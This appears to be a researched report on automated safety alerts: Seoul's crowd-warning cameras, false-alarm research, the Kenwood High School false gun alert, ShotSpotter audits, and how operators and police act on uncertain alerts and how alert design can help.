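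Nobody should leave a gate open at random when people are in obvious danger. In doubtful cases, a service could randomly assign one of two reasonable responses, such as closing the gate or sending two stewards, and compare the results, while letting staff overrule the computer. Alternatively, it could compare crowds just above the alert threshold with those just below it, which are about equally dangerous but get no response. This second method doesn't require randomisation, but the log must include measurements that did not trigger an alert.

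### Seoul since the Itaewon crush

On 29 October 2022, during the Halloween weekend, a crush in a narrow, sloping alley in Seoul's Itaewon district killed 159 people. A government audit blamed the police and local authorities. Financial News' *Government* (2025) reports that they failed to prepare or respond promptly, although they expected large crowds.

Seoul has since built a crowd-warning system. The South China Morning Post reported on a 2023 drill for it with about 150 volunteers. The system was due to have 909 cameras by the end of that year and to issue its first warnings at three people per square metre. By October 2026, the city had 1,094 crowd-sensing cameras (Kim Han-bin, 2026, *핼러윈 당일 '이태원로 전면 통제'*). For Halloween, it concentrated on 361 of them in 14 busy areas. The system automatically alerts the city, police and fire command centres when density reaches five to six people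 per square metre (Lee, 2026, *AI, drones guard nightlife districts as Seoul ramps up Halloween safety measures*).

Operators check some alerts against a second source. When the interior ministry's crowd-gathering system sends a risk notice, staff immediately look at the place through AI cameras, according to *내달 1일까지 핼러윈 ‘4대 핫플’ 비상* (Park, 2026). This can catch a mistaken estimate of the crowd's size, but it can't confirm that a crush is coming, because both systems mainly measure how crowded the place is.

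An alert set at five to six people per square metre may also come rather late. At San Fermín, average density rose steadily from about four people per square metre half an hour before the ceremony to nearly six at the start. An alert at five would have come roughly 15 minutes after the crowd began to oscillate. A lower threshold would give earlier warning but produce many more alerts about crowds that disperse by themselves.

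Such a system is hard to judge by its results. On the night of 28–29 October 2023, Mapo's system sent warnings at 12:47 and 1:58 a.m., when about 50,000 people, twice the usual number, were in the Hongdae nightlife district. No serious accident happened. The Asia Business Daily's *Halloween Late Night 50,000 Gathered in Hongdae* credits AI crowd management with preventing accidents in its headline, but the district, police and fire service also had 1,710 people there. The same newspaper's *Park Gang-su, Mayor of Mapo-gu, Pushes for Work Until 3 AM* says the crowd kept growing despite repeated warnings, so officials met to assess the situation. Staff then kept order on a newly opened walkway.

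The alerts may have brought about that meeting, and the walkway may have prevented a crush. But officials might have opened the walkway anyway, or the crowd might have been safe without it. The warnings certainly did not disperse people by themselves.

In 2025, about 110,000 people came to Hongdae between 9 and 11 p.m., and electronic signs frequently showed "Very Crowded". The Asia Business Daily's *Hongdae Draws 110,000, Returning to Pre-Disaster Levels* reports several dangerous moments when people in costume stopped for photographs and the crowd behind them surged forward. A service could learn a great deal by recording such surges and checking whether an alert preceded them. Surges are far more common than deaths, and a sudden stop can cause a surge without any gradual rise in density.

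The city estimated that Hongdae had 120,000 to 125,000 visitors and Itaewon 30,000 to 32,000 at 10 p.m. on Halloween 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Up to 125,000 gather in Seoul's Hongdae area on Halloween* (2026). Earlier that evening, fences kept Hongdae's crowd fairly orderly and moving in one direction, according to Kim Hyo-jin's *'핼러윈' 홍대 12만·이태원 2만 인파* (2026).

Those fences went up because Halloween was coming, and much of the rest of the response was also planned around the date. The city's plan assigned 1,620 staff to Itaewon and 326 to Hongdae. That evening, this came to about one for every 19 visitors in Itaewon and one for every 375 in Hongdae. Itaewon's history probably influenced that choice more than any camera reading did. Alerts can still help officials decide when to take further steps. Trains could skip crowded stations, and The Korea Times' *Police to deploy 7,800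 personnel nationwide for crowd safety during Halloween* (2026) says officers would restrict entry if density became dangerous.

News coverage from 2025 and 2026 describes crowd sizes, staff numbers and equipment. To find out whether the alerts help, researchers would need the number of alerts, what staff did after each one and how the crowd then moved.

### What weather warnings suggest

Weather forecasters have studied the effects of false warnings far more thoroughly than camera services have. They can also find out whether a warning was right even if everyone acts on it, because taking shelter from a tornado doesn't stop the tornado. A station that closes its gates after a warning cannot, because the closure may have prevented the incident.

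*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) provides the strongest evidence that false warnings do harm. The study compared deaths and injuries from US tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 with the local false-alarm ratio, the share of tornado warnings that no tornado followed. Where this ratio was one standard deviation higher, a tornado killed an estimated 12% to 29% more people and injured 14% to 32% more, after adjustment for other differences. The study did not observe whether people ignored warnings, so something else about those places could explain part of the effect. But it measured deaths and injuries, which laboratory experiments on alarms cannot do.

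Survey results are mixed on whether false warnings make people less likely to act. In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues found that people in counties with more false warnings were less likely to report taking protective action, but people's impressions of how often warnings were false did not match the official figures. In *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), Lim, Liu and Egnoto surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States and found that neither the local false-alarm ratio nor the number of warnings predicted whether people took protective action. People who thought more warnings were false were more likely to act. In *Crying Wolf* (1998), Dow and Cutter similarly found that unnecessary hurricane evacuations had little effect on residents' later decisions to leave.

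These surveys relied on people's own reports, and people may have acted less cautiously than they reported. The surveys are still good evidence against assuming that every false warning makes the public less responsive.

LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) tested the effect directly in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*. Participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads, using a temperature forecast and a computer's advice. Salting cost money, but failing to salt before a freeze brought a large penalty. Very high and very low false-alarm rates both led to worse decisions, while lowering the rate slightly made no significant difference. The very low rate probably made decisions worse because the advice then missed some freezing nights. Giving people the probability of freezing improved their compliance with the advice and their decisions.

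The road-salting task resembles control-room work more than a tornado survey does, because participants repeatedly chose whether to pay for a precaution on behalf of other people. But they found out each time whether the temperature had fallen below freezing, whereas an operator who closes a gate does not find out whether closing it was necessary.

Other differences make it risky to assume that operators respond as the public does. A household may get a few tornado warnings a year, while an operator may get a few alerts an hour. People who hear a siren can look at the sky, turn on the television or ask a neighbour, and their own lives are at stake. Tornado warnings are also right much more often than many camera alerts, since about one in four is true, roughly 260 times the share in the example with 100 cameras. Even if residents keep responding when three in four warnings are false, that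 is no reason to expect operators to keep responding when nearly all their alerts are false.

No experiment has directly tested how professional operators respond to warnings of future crowd danger. In the alarm experiments with students and airport screeners, the failure or bomb was already present when a true alarm sounded. Researchers could show operators recordings of dense crowds, stop each recording several minutes before the outcome and ask whether to close a gate. By varying how often the warnings are right, and telling only some operators what happened afterwards, they could measure the cry-wolf effect separately from the effect of never learning the outcome. Because nobody had held back the crowds in the recordings, the researchers would also know which closures had been needed.

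## How an alert changes what police officers do on the ground

An operator can check most alerts by looking at a picture, but police officers often have to confront someone to find out whether an alert is correct. Officers also tend to know less than the operator did, because each person who handles an alert passes on only part of the information. Officers told about a suspected gun may not have seen the image or the software's score, or heard about the operator's doubts.

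### How doubt disappears

Gillooly (2020), in *How 911 callers and call-takers impact police encounters with the public*, analysed the emergency call that led police in Cambridge, Massachusetts, to arrest the Harvard professor Henry Louis Gates Jr. at his own home in July 2009. Gates's front door had jammed, and he and his driver pushed it open. A woman outside told the call-taker that two men had forced their way in. She also said that they had suitcases, might live there and might just have had trouble with their key.

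The call-taker asked whether the men were breaking in, and the caller said she had no idea. He then asked which apartment they "broke into". He had to choose an incident type from a list, and treated the call as a break-in rather than something less urgent, such as a suspicious circumstance. The dispatcher told officers about a possible break-in in progress by two suspects who had "barged" into the home and had suitcases. The message kept the word "possible" but left out the caller's suggestion that the suitcases meant the men might live there, so the suitcases sounded like part of a burglary. The sergeant who arrested Gates had driven the wrong way down a one-way street to get there quickly.

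Gillooly, who has worked as a call-taker, explains that call-takers see sending too many officers as merely wrong but sending too few as potentially disastrous. They therefore tend to assume the worst when a caller is unsure. Such caution may be sensible for each person in the chain, but the next person can't tell how much of the message is evidence and how much is caution. Older studies that Gillooly cites found that officers downgraded 20% to 40% of crime calls from some call centres after reaching the scene.

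Nobody can know whether a more accurate message would have prevented Gates's arrest. Gillooly thinks a more accurate message might have prevented the death of Tamir Rice, a 12-year-old whom a Cleveland police officer shot in 2014. The caller had said that Rice was "probably a juvenile" and that his gun was "probably fake", but the dispatcher passed on neither comment.

An automated alert can pass through several people before it reaches a patrol. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021) describes this process for ShotSpotter, which uses microphones to detect and locate possible gunshots. Software flags a sound, and a reviewer at the company listens to it and decides whether it was gunfire. A police analyst then reports the alert to the city's emergency centre, which dispatches a patrol. A police order gives every alert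 the same priority as a gun crime in progress, even if the reviewer almost dismissed the sound.

For about one alert in ten, the emergency centre's record lacked the police district and beat, even though the software had calculated a location. Some officers also get the alerts on their phones, much as London officers received face matches on handheld devices, and can set off before anyone dispatches them.

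### Telling officers about a gun

The best evidence that such messages affect the decision to shoot comes from an experiment by Paul Taylor, a criminologist and former police officer. In *Dispatch Priming and the Police Decision to Use Deadly Force*, Taylor (2020) randomly assigned 306 serving officers to hear one of three versions of a call before they faced a suspect in a firearms simulator. The officers carried laser guns and watched the scene on a large screen, according to Forensic Magazine's *Incorrect Dispatch Information Linked to Deadly Force*. Every version reported a possible trespass in progress, but one warned that the man might have a gun and another mentioned that he was talking on a mobile phone.

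Inlander's *Study* reports that when a man pulled a phone from his pocket, 62% of officers who had heard that he might have a gun shot him, compared with 6% of those who had heard about a phone. A difference this large would be very unlikely to arise by chance, even if each group had only 50 officers.

The 56-point gap combines the harm of a false message with the benefit of an accurate one, because the second group knew about the phone in advance. It therefore doesn't show that the false warning alone made officers ten times more likely to shoot. It is also not a reason for dispatchers to keep quiet about suspected guns, because a warning may save an officer's life when the gun is real.

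What I find most worrying about many proposals to preserve doubt is absent here: the warning was already uncertain.

Most officers shot the man even though they had heard only that he might have a gun. An officer who hears "might" or "possible" can't tell whether the chance is 1% or 90%. Gillooly proposes adding a box for call-takers to tick when a caller is very unsure, but Taylor's result suggests that officers would also need to know why the report is doubtful.

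Shooting at a screen has no real consequences, and a simulator may offer fewer alternatives to shooting, such as taking cover and waiting, than a street does. Taylor also used a dispatcher's message rather than a software alert, and officers might be more sceptical if they knew the message came from a camera system. In *Police shootings linked to inaccurate dispatch information* (2020), Taylor calls the findings "clues" to preventing future errors, which seems about right. In *Implicit Attitudes, Explicit Attitudes, and Priming*, Forepaugh (2020) provides some support with a preliminary analysis of other simulations, in which the threat described by the dispatcher mattered more to the officer's decision than the suspect's race.

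### The Kenwood High School case

On 20 October 2025, armed police went to Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, because of an alert that school safety staff had already cancelled. The alert came from Omnilert, whose software searches security video for guns. Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student, had been eating Doritos outside the school after football practice.

Four current and former students sued Omnilert, the school system and the police in November 2026. The official timeline comes from a joint statement by the schools, the police and a county councilman, published by Baltimore County Public Schools (2025). The students' allegations, which no court has tested, come from summaries of their complaint in Bot Mutiny's *Omnilert Sued Over AI Gun Alert on Doritos Bag* (2026) and in *Lawyers’ Committee Files Lawsuit on Behalf of Black Students Detained and Searched* (2026), by the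 Lawyers’ Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, whose lawyers represent the students.

| Time | Official account | What the students allege |
|---|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sent an alert for review | The alert gave a 90% probability of a gun, and Omnilert's own reviewers failed to spot the mistake |
| 7:05–7:06 | Two school safety officials and a police liaison reviewed the alert and cancelled it | The system sent a second text message about the cancellation |
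| 7:17 | The principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct | The principal sent a screenshot without having acknowledged the cancellation |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrived, responding to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon" | At least six police cars came, and officers with guns drawn handcuffed and searched the four students |

It is undisputed that staff cancelled the alert, the principal reported it anyway and police came. News reports at the time, including Tsui and Sottile's *Student handcuffed after Doritos bag mistaken for a gun*, also described armed police handcuffing and searching Allen. How many students police handcuffed, the details of the search and the conduct of Omnilert's reviewers are matters for the court.

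Maryland's Inspector General for Education investigated in the weeks after the incident. According to The Baltimore Banner, the investigators found that 15 people had received the alert, ten of them in the police department. The principal had opened it from a text message, followed a link to the video and enlarged the image. According to the report, someone zooming in on a phone screen could overlook the text about the cancellation. The principal told investigators about trying to reach safety staff and noticing the cancellation only after police reported clearing the school grounds.

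The principal's doubts may also not have reached the patrol officers. Bureau of AI's *Canceled AI Gun Alert Still Brought Armed Police*, a blog post on AI governance, says the principal's text to the school's police officer reportedly called the object "maybe not" a gun. If so, the description had changed to "a weapon" by the time patrol officers responded, six minutes after the principal's report. They hadn't received word of the cancellation either, even though a police liaison had taken part in the review.

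The alleged 90% probability would have misled anyone who read it as the chance that a gun was present. The software's score probably measured how much the image looked like a gun, which is a poor guide to that chance where guns are very rare. The inspector general found that fewer than 1% of the county's alerts had required a call to the police. This doesn't strictly contradict the 90% figure, because it covers alerts with every score, and some may have shown real guns carried by police officers.

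It is also unclear what set off the software. Omnilert blamed the lighting on the bag and other problems with the image. The inspector general attributed the alert to the position, angle and movement of Allen's hand, which held an unidentified object near his hip or pocket. The report found no racial bias in the detection because the software doesn't consider race. Allen's grandfather disagreed, and also questioned whether the principal would have called the police about white students. Neither a finding about the software nor a single case is enough to answer that second question.

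### Did the system work?

School officials said at the time that Omnilert had worked as intended, and the complaint quotes the company as saying the process "had functioned as intended". This can reasonably be argued, since the software is supposed to find possible guns quickly and leave people to reject the mistakes, and people rejected this one within two minutes. Omnilert also says everyone who received the alert received the cancellation, according to Bureau of AI. After the students sued, a company spokesperson apologised for how frightened they and their relatives had been, according to Bot Mutiny.

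The argument holds for the detector and the official review, but it doesn't account for the other people who received the alert. Baltimore County Public Schools says that other administrators and staff get alerts only "for awareness purposes", but any of them could call the police. If each of 15 recipients had a one-in-10,000 chance of missing a cancellation and calling the police, that would happen about once in every 670 cancelled alerts. The county's schools have had thousands of alerts since 2023.

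Omnilert's defence is also weaker if its own reviewers saw the image first, as the students allege. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) reports that company staff review alerts before passing them to school security. If they reviewed all the county's alerts, more than 99% of the alerts they passed on still needed no police response. The company may want reviewers to forward anything doubtful, but then schools should not treat an alert as already confirmed by a person.

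Training may have been another problem. Investigators heard that principals had received in-person training before the system went live, but could not verify this because nobody supplied attendance records. The school system retrained administrators and police that November. *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips* (Griffith, 2026) reports that the lawsuit accuses officials of having had no protocols to protect students against false alerts. Officials did have a procedure for cancelling alerts, so the stronger criticism is that cancelling an alert did not stop other people from acting on it.

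A few weeks after the Kenwood incident, another Omnilert alert brought police to Parkville High School in the same county. WMAR's *AI gun detection system prompts false alarm at Baltimore County high school* reports that staff moved students elsewhere while officers searched the building and found no weapon.

### What a wrong dispatch costs

In the earlier control room example, checking a false alert cost about 25 cents of an operator's time. If the alert sends out four officers for half an hour, at $60 an hour each, it costs $120. That may be a small price for finding a real gun, but the figure leaves out what happens to the person the officers confront.

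The students allege that one officer said, "thanks for not running away, that would have been a real problem." A month later, Allen was in therapy and avoided the benches where police had found him, his grandfather told The Baltimore Banner. An operator who makes a mistake can close the image, but officers cannot undo a search or the effect of pointing a gun at someone.

The small risk of a shooting could outweigh all the other costs. Suppose one in 1,000 unarmed people whom police confront after a false gun alert makes a movement like the one in Taylor's simulator. If the 56-point difference held on the street, false information would lead to about one more wrongful shooting per 1,800 confrontations than accurate information would. If the harm of each shooting is valued at $10 million, that adds about $5,600 to the cost of every confrontation, nearly 50 times the cost of the officers' time.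 The one-in-1,000 figure is invented, and the simulator may exaggerate the difference, but even a tenth of that risk would cost more than the officers' time.

A principal, like an operator who fears blame for dismissing a true alert, has reason to report a doubtful one, because other people suffer almost all of these harms.

### What happens after gunshot alerts

Unlike a gun detector, which points officers towards a particular person, a gunshot detector gives them only a place, so they may find nobody there or have to decide for themselves whom to stop. Chicago police responded to 50,176 ShotSpotter alerts between January 2020 and May 2021, and the Chicago Office of Inspector General matched these to other police records.

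| Recorded result | Alerts | Share of all alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of a gun-related crime | 4,556 | 9.1% |
| At least one person stopped | 1,056 | 2.1% |
| At least one person patted down | 825 | 1.6% |
| At least one arrest after a stop | 244 | 0.5% |
| At least one gun recovered after a stop | 152 | 0.3% |

Some of the 91% of alerts with no recorded evidence of a gun-related crime may have been correct, because people can fire a gun and leave before police arrive, without hitting anyone or leaving shell casings that officers find. About 17% of all alerts also had no recorded outcome. Of the rest, 10.9% produced evidence of a gun-related crime. These records are not enough to calculate the system's positive predictive value.

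In the matched records, officers patted someone down after 825 alerts but recovered guns after at most 152 of them, so at least 673 alerts led to a pat-down but no recovered gun. These records probably omit some stops and guns. The inspector general blamed the police department's record-keeping for making a proper evaluation difficult.

*Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood*, by ShotSpotter's supplier, SoundThinking, replies that the inspector general's report audited how police used the tool, not how well it worked, and relied on incomplete data. Both points are fair. But the inspector general concluded that the available data did not clearly demonstrate the system's value to the police, and the missing data cannot show that value either.

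The New York City comptroller's 2024 audit similarly found that police confirmed between 8% and 20% of ShotSpotter alerts as shootings in the months it sampled from 2022 and 2023. In June 2023, they confirmed 13% of 940 alerts. As in Chicago, an unconfirmed alert may still have been gunfire.

The best argument for gunshot detection is that it can send help when nobody calls. The Chicago report cites research from Washington, DC, in which residents called the emergency number about only 12.4% of gunfire incidents. However, that research counted incidents using ShotSpotter's own detections. If half of those detections were fireworks or other noises that nobody reported as gunfire, residents would have reported about 25% of the real incidents.

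In Chicago, 1,373 alerts, or about one in 37, led police to record a murder or aggravated battery with a handgun. A few minutes might have mattered most to victims in these cases, although many people may also have called for help. *Use of ShotSpotter detection technology decreases prehospital time for patients sustaining gunshot wounds* (Goldenberg et al., 2019) found that victims in Camden, New Jersey, reached hospital sooner when ShotSpotter had detected the shooting, but did not find a significant difference in deaths.

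Research on crime is less encouraging. The Chicago report cites a study of St. Louis that found no significant reduction in crime after the city installed ShotSpotter, although police responses to reported gunfire rose by 80%. Emergency calls about gunfire fell by about 30%. Another study, covering 68 large metropolitan counties from 1999 to 2016, found no significant effect on gun homicides or arrests. The sensors may cover only part of a county, so county figures could hide a local benefit, but they are evidence against a large effect.

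A correct alert can also lead to a death. In March 2021, a Chicago officer responding to a ShotSpotter alert chased and killed 13-year-old Adam Toledo. Police said Toledo had been holding a gun that another man had fired minutes earlier, Fox News reported. Video showed that Toledo had dropped the gun just before the officer fired.

### When past alerts become a reason to stop someone

Alerts can affect how officers treat people even when no new alert has arrived. The Chicago Office of Inspector General found another 1,366 stop reports that mentioned ShotSpotter but did not match an alert by number, and examined 72 of them. In ten of those, officers cited the frequency of alerts in the area as a reason for stopping someone or for how they handled the stop. Only one of the ten stops led to an arrest.

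In one report, a man crossing the street made an obscene gesture at officers and shouted at them. The officers noticed a heavy object in his hoodie pocket and wrote that they reasonably believed it might be a gun because of the many alerts and gang activity nearby. They patted him down and found no weapon. In another report, officers approached a badly parked car in an area known for its alerts, searched a nervous passenger for weapons and found none. The only arrest followed a chase in which a man dropped a gun, picked it up and threw it onto a roof.

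If the sample was representative, officers cited past alerts in about 190 of the 1,366 reports. This is a rough estimate because the inspector general chose one report per quarter from each of 12 districts, regardless of how many reports each district had. It also leaves out stops in which past alerts influenced an officer who did not mention them. The sample shows that some officers used alerts in this way, but not how many stops happened only because of them.

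The US Supreme Court has held that officers may not stop someone solely for being in an area of expected crime, but that they may consider the area along with other facts. A history of alerts may well be relevant, since frequent alerts probably indicate more gunfire. But they are much weaker evidence about any particular person. Even if an area's history tripled the chance that a passer-by was carrying an illegal gun, from one in 1,000 to three in 1,000, 997 of every 1,000 passers-by would still not have one.

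Each alert is an uncertain judgement about a sound, and police found evidence of a gun crime after only about one in 11. But officers who remember an area as having "many ShotSpotter alerts" may treat them all as shootings. The number of alerts also depends on where the city put its sensors, which were in only 12 police districts. An equally violent neighbourhood without sensors would have no alerts for an officer to cite.

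## Measures that help operators judge alerts

A control room can change what operators see with an alert, what they practise and how much they may decide for themselves. Some changes help operators tell true alerts from false ones, while others only make them more willing to accept or dismiss alerts, which reduces one kind of error but increases another.

### Graded alerts

An ordinary alert looks the same whether the detector's score was barely over the threshold or far above it. A graded alert, also called a likelihood alarm, adds a second, higher threshold that separates red alarms from amber warnings. Graded alerts are meant to counter the cry-wolf effect by showing operators which alerts most deserve attention.

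Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988) tested graded alerts in *Likelihood Alarm Displays*. People did a tracking task while watching four numbers for a signal, and graded alerts could improve how they divided their attention. The experiment had only a handful of participants, and Schuler notes that graded alerts worked better than plain ones only when the tracking was difficult.

Wiczorek and Manzey ran a larger test in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments* (2014). Sixty people ordered supplies for a simulated chemical plant while deciding which containers to repair. Half had a plain alarm, and the other half had graded alerts, in which 14 of every 16 red alarms were true. Half of each group could check a container's data before deciding whether to repair it.

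| | Plain alarm | Amber warning | Red alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acted on, when checking was impossible | 67% | 31% | 99% |
| Checked, when checking was possible | 92% | 92% | 37% |
| Acted on unchecked, when checking was possible | 1% | 1% | 63% |

People with graded alerts made fewer wrong decisions than people without them when neither group could check the alerts. When both groups could check, they made equally few wrong decisions, but people with graded alerts completed more orders because they spent less time checking red alarms.

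However, Wiczorek and Manzey acknowledge that the cry-wolf effect moved to the amber warnings. In the example with 100 cameras, suppose the amber threshold has a false-alarm rate of 1% and the red one 0.01%. About one red alarm in 18 would be true, compared with one amber warning in 2,800. But 35% of all incidents would appear as amber warnings, so an operator who learned to ignore amber warnings would miss those incidents. Grading makes most sense where operators cannot check every alert, because it lets them start with the alerts most likely to be true.

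Alerts with more levels of likelihood may help operators make better decisions. Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, found fewer wrong decisions with four levels than with three or two. Bustamante and Bliss (2005), in *Effects of Workload and Likelihood Information on Human Response to Alarm Signals*, concluded that people may respond less often to graded alerts but are better at picking out the true ones, especially under a high workload. However, Schuler describes a radar simulation in which graded alerts changed where people looked and how readily they reported a target, but not how well they told targets from other objects. In Zhou's baggage experiment, students who had the most accurate software and graded messages did worse than the software alone.

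The colours should reflect how often alerts at each level have proved correct at that site. The software's raw score can mislead people, as the alleged 90% score at Kenwood High School might have done.

### Access to the evidence

Letting operators check an alert against other data can reduce both blind acceptance and blind dismissal. In the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, participants could not make such checks. Among 35 students for whom half or fewer of the alarms were true, 16 ignored more than 90% of alarms and three responded to nearly all of them. Other participants who were given access to the underlying data left far fewer alarms unanswered.

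Being able to check alerts helps less when checking is slow. In another of Schuler's experiments, 125 students in five groups steered a simulated drone and could leave that task to check alerts. In the groups where only 18% or 33% of alerts were true, students often ignored alerts without checking them. Schuler says the delay and the difficulty of the task made checking more burdensome than intended.

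Checks in the chemical plant were also unusually conclusive, because operators could count the green marks, 15 on a sound container and 16 on a faulty one. Checking a camera view often leaves some doubt, especially when the alert is a forecast.

The main burden of checking alerts is the time it takes. Automatically opening the right image, along with footage from the seconds before the alert and a neighbouring camera's view, might cut a 30-second check to ten seconds. At one alert a minute, that would give operators 20 more minutes an hour to watch cameras without alerts.

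### Telling operators how often alerts are right

Operators who misjudge a detector's accuracy may rely on it too much or too little. Telling them how accurate it is should help with both errors, but the effect depends on which accuracy figure they are given.

Schuler reanalysed an experiment in which 60 students used an aid to look for threats while steering. At the lower of its two accuracy levels, 54% of its alerts and 92% of its silences were correct. Students learned one of three things about it, with these results in the second half of the trials:

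| What students were told | Silences they checked | Total score |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all its messages that were correct | 49% | 265 |
| Share of alerts and share of silences that were correct | 14% | 278 |
| Share of threats and share of safe scenes it classified correctly | 64% | 256 |

The students who did best knew the predictive values. Those who knew the hit rate would have had to calculate them with Bayes' rule, which few people can do in their heads. Schuler cites a study in which 48 physicians correctly calculated the chance of disease after a positive test in 10% of cases when given probabilities and in 46% when given counts of patients. Telling operators that "one of the last 1,050 alerts was real" is therefore probably better than giving them a percentage.

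In a second experiment, Schuler compared telling people the predictive values with telling them nothing. Seventy-eight students did 100 trials with an aid whose alerts were right 67% of the time. One group received the values as percentages, one received them as counts, and one received no information. By the last quarter of the trials, all three groups followed 55% to 57% of alerts without checking. The two informed groups adjusted only slightly faster. Students saw the result of every trial, so the uninformed group soon learned much the same thing from experience. Camera operators rarely get such feedback, so they might benefit more from being told the predictive values.

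A service that knows how many of its alerts are false can easily tell its operators, but an operator who hears that 1,049 of every 1,050 alerts are false may stop opening them. The service should therefore also explain the harm a missed incident would cause and why a short check is still worthwhile.

### Showing what triggered the alert

An outline around a suspected gun can help an operator see at once that the object is only a bag strap, or find a real gun that is easy to overlook. Experiments on explanations of AI advice suggest that the benefit of an explanation depends on whether it makes the advice easier to check.

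Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, ran five experiments in which 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI system. People were less likely to follow wrong advice when an explanation made a hard maze much easier to check. But Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found that explanations made people more likely to accept AI advice whether it was right or wrong. The two results are compatible because people can see that a line through a maze is wrong when it hits a wall, while a list of reasons can sound convincing without giving them any way to test the answer.

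An outline on a camera image makes an alert about an object easy to check. But when the alert is about a group walking "abnormally", an outline around the group shows where the software found something odd without showing that anything is wrong.

Outlines also draw attention away from the rest of the picture, as the misplaced frames in the baggage studies did. Huegli and colleagues cite eye-tracking research in which people mainly inspected the marked areas, and an older experiment in which students missed most knives when the software marked the wrong place. Those students saw grey images, while the professional screeners in the newer study saw colour images, which may have made the effect smaller. Operators could avoid some of this harm by looking at the whole picture first and asking for the outline only if they cannot find what caused the alert.

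### Deciding before seeing the machine's answer

People who have already formed a judgement may find it easier to notice when the machine is wrong. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) made this idea prominent. In its experiment, 199 people chose healthier ingredients for meals with help from a simulated AI system. Some had to either decide before seeing the system's suggestion, wait for the suggestion, or ask for it. They followed fewer wrong suggestions than people who immediately saw a suggestion and an explanation, but they liked the designs less. The benefit was greater for people who enjoy thinking hard.

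Later work suggests that deciding first partly makes people more stubborn. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with AI help. Those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong, which is a drawback if the software is usually right. People who decide first can also still defer to advice. The cadets and members of the public in Kahn and colleagues' aircraft experiment all answered before getting advice, and many still abandoned correct answers.

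This measure is hard to use in a control room, because an operator who opens an image in response to an alert already knows that the software found something. A service could hide this by mixing alert images with ordinary ones from the same cameras and asking operators what, if anything, needs attention. Operators might also spot events that the software missed. But adding one ordinary image for every alert would double the number of images to check, and urgent alerts could wait longer. Mixing is more practical for face recognition, where officers could judge some pairs of faces that the software had not matched.

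### Training, test events and feedback

Training can expose operators to the system's mistakes before they encounter them at work. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) tested this in *Misuse of automated decision aids* with 24 people who used a diagnostic aid in a simulated process plant. Those who had experienced failures during practice checked the aid's advice more thoroughly afterwards, though still not always enough.

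This kind of training suits a detector that is nearly always right, such as the Metropolitan Police's current face-recognition system. When nearly every alert is false, operators need practice with true alerts, particularly those that look harmless.

Practice should also cover different kinds of mistake, because real systems make more than one kind. In the study of misplaced frames, Huegli and colleagues found that screeners whose wrong alarms all appeared on bags containing a gun or knife accepted fewer of those alarms than the other groups did. They may have learned that a wrong alarm meant something else was in the bag. Screeners who saw two kinds of wrong alarm could not use that rule.

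Airports test screeners during ordinary work. Threat image projection adds a recorded image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag, and inspectors send simulated weapons through checkpoints. These tests address screeners' tendency to miss rare targets and let managers measure each screener's performance.

A control room could do the same with recorded or staged incidents. If test alerts made up 2% of the total in the camera example, an operator would get about ten in an eight-hour shift, compared with one real incident every 17 hours. Some test events should come without an alert, because test alerts measure only whether operators accept them, not whether they make omission errors. The system must also identify a test as soon as the operator responds, before anyone contacts a patrol, because relying on a later cancellation is dangerous, as the Kenwood case shows.

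Feedback has mixed effects. In the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, a buzzer sounded after each mistake in 100 practice trials, and most students then estimated the alarm's accuracy quite well. But if nearly all the feedback operators receive is that an alert was false, they may demand more and more evidence before accepting one. A possible remedy is short bursts of practice with many targets and full feedback. In *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks*, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2007) found that such practice helped people keep finding targets in later periods when targets were rare and feedback was absent. A few minutes of it during each shift would cost much less than a second operator.

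People who expect more targets accept more false ones, so test events can also increase unnecessary dispatches. A service that uses test events should check whether this happens.

### An alert about the operator's own attention

None of these measures helps much with an event that the software misses on a camera nobody is watching. A tool called Scantracker addresses this by tracking the operator's eyes. Marois and colleagues tested it with working operators at Quebec City's airport. A mixed-reality headset displayed yellow arrows around a neglected camera and an orange bar around one that the operator had watched for too long. When the operator's eye movements suggested fading vigilance, a small picture of a clipboard and coffee cup cued them to close their eyes for ten seconds.

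Ten operators completed 25 sessions lasting about an hour each. Four used the tool and six worked as usual, depending on their shifts. The researchers measured workload, comfort and how useful operators thought the notices were, but not whether operators detected more incidents. Security rules barred the researchers from interfering with real surveillance.

Workload was low with or without the tool. Operators who used it rated the notices about neglected cameras 4 out of 10 for usefulness on average, and the other two types lower. These averages are very uncertain because they come from so few people. One operator said the tool was a useful reminder to look at the cameras during other work. Another had trouble concentrating on paperwork while waiting for the next notice.

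Operators without Scantracker rated their own performance at 9.4 out of 10, compared with 6.2 for those who had it. The researchers suggest that the tool may have made its users more aware of what they were neglecting. It may also have distracted them, or the two groups may have judged themselves differently. In an earlier laboratory test, Scantracker changed how people searched the screens but did not improve their detection of incidents. It is therefore still unclear whether the tool makes anyone safer. Operators could also come to ignore its notices, as they do other alerts.

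### Fixed rules

A service can also take some decisions away from the operator. For explosives alarms at airports, Huegli and colleagues recommended that staff search every flagged bag, whatever the screener thought of the image.

A bag search may also uncover a knife when the alarm marked the wrong object. According to Huegli and colleagues, explosives detectors flag 6% to 20% of harmless bags, and some countries still let screeners dismiss alarms on screen because searching every flagged bag would slow the queue. Newer scanners may flag 5% or less of harmless bags. The researchers expect that airports could then search every flagged bag without extra staff.

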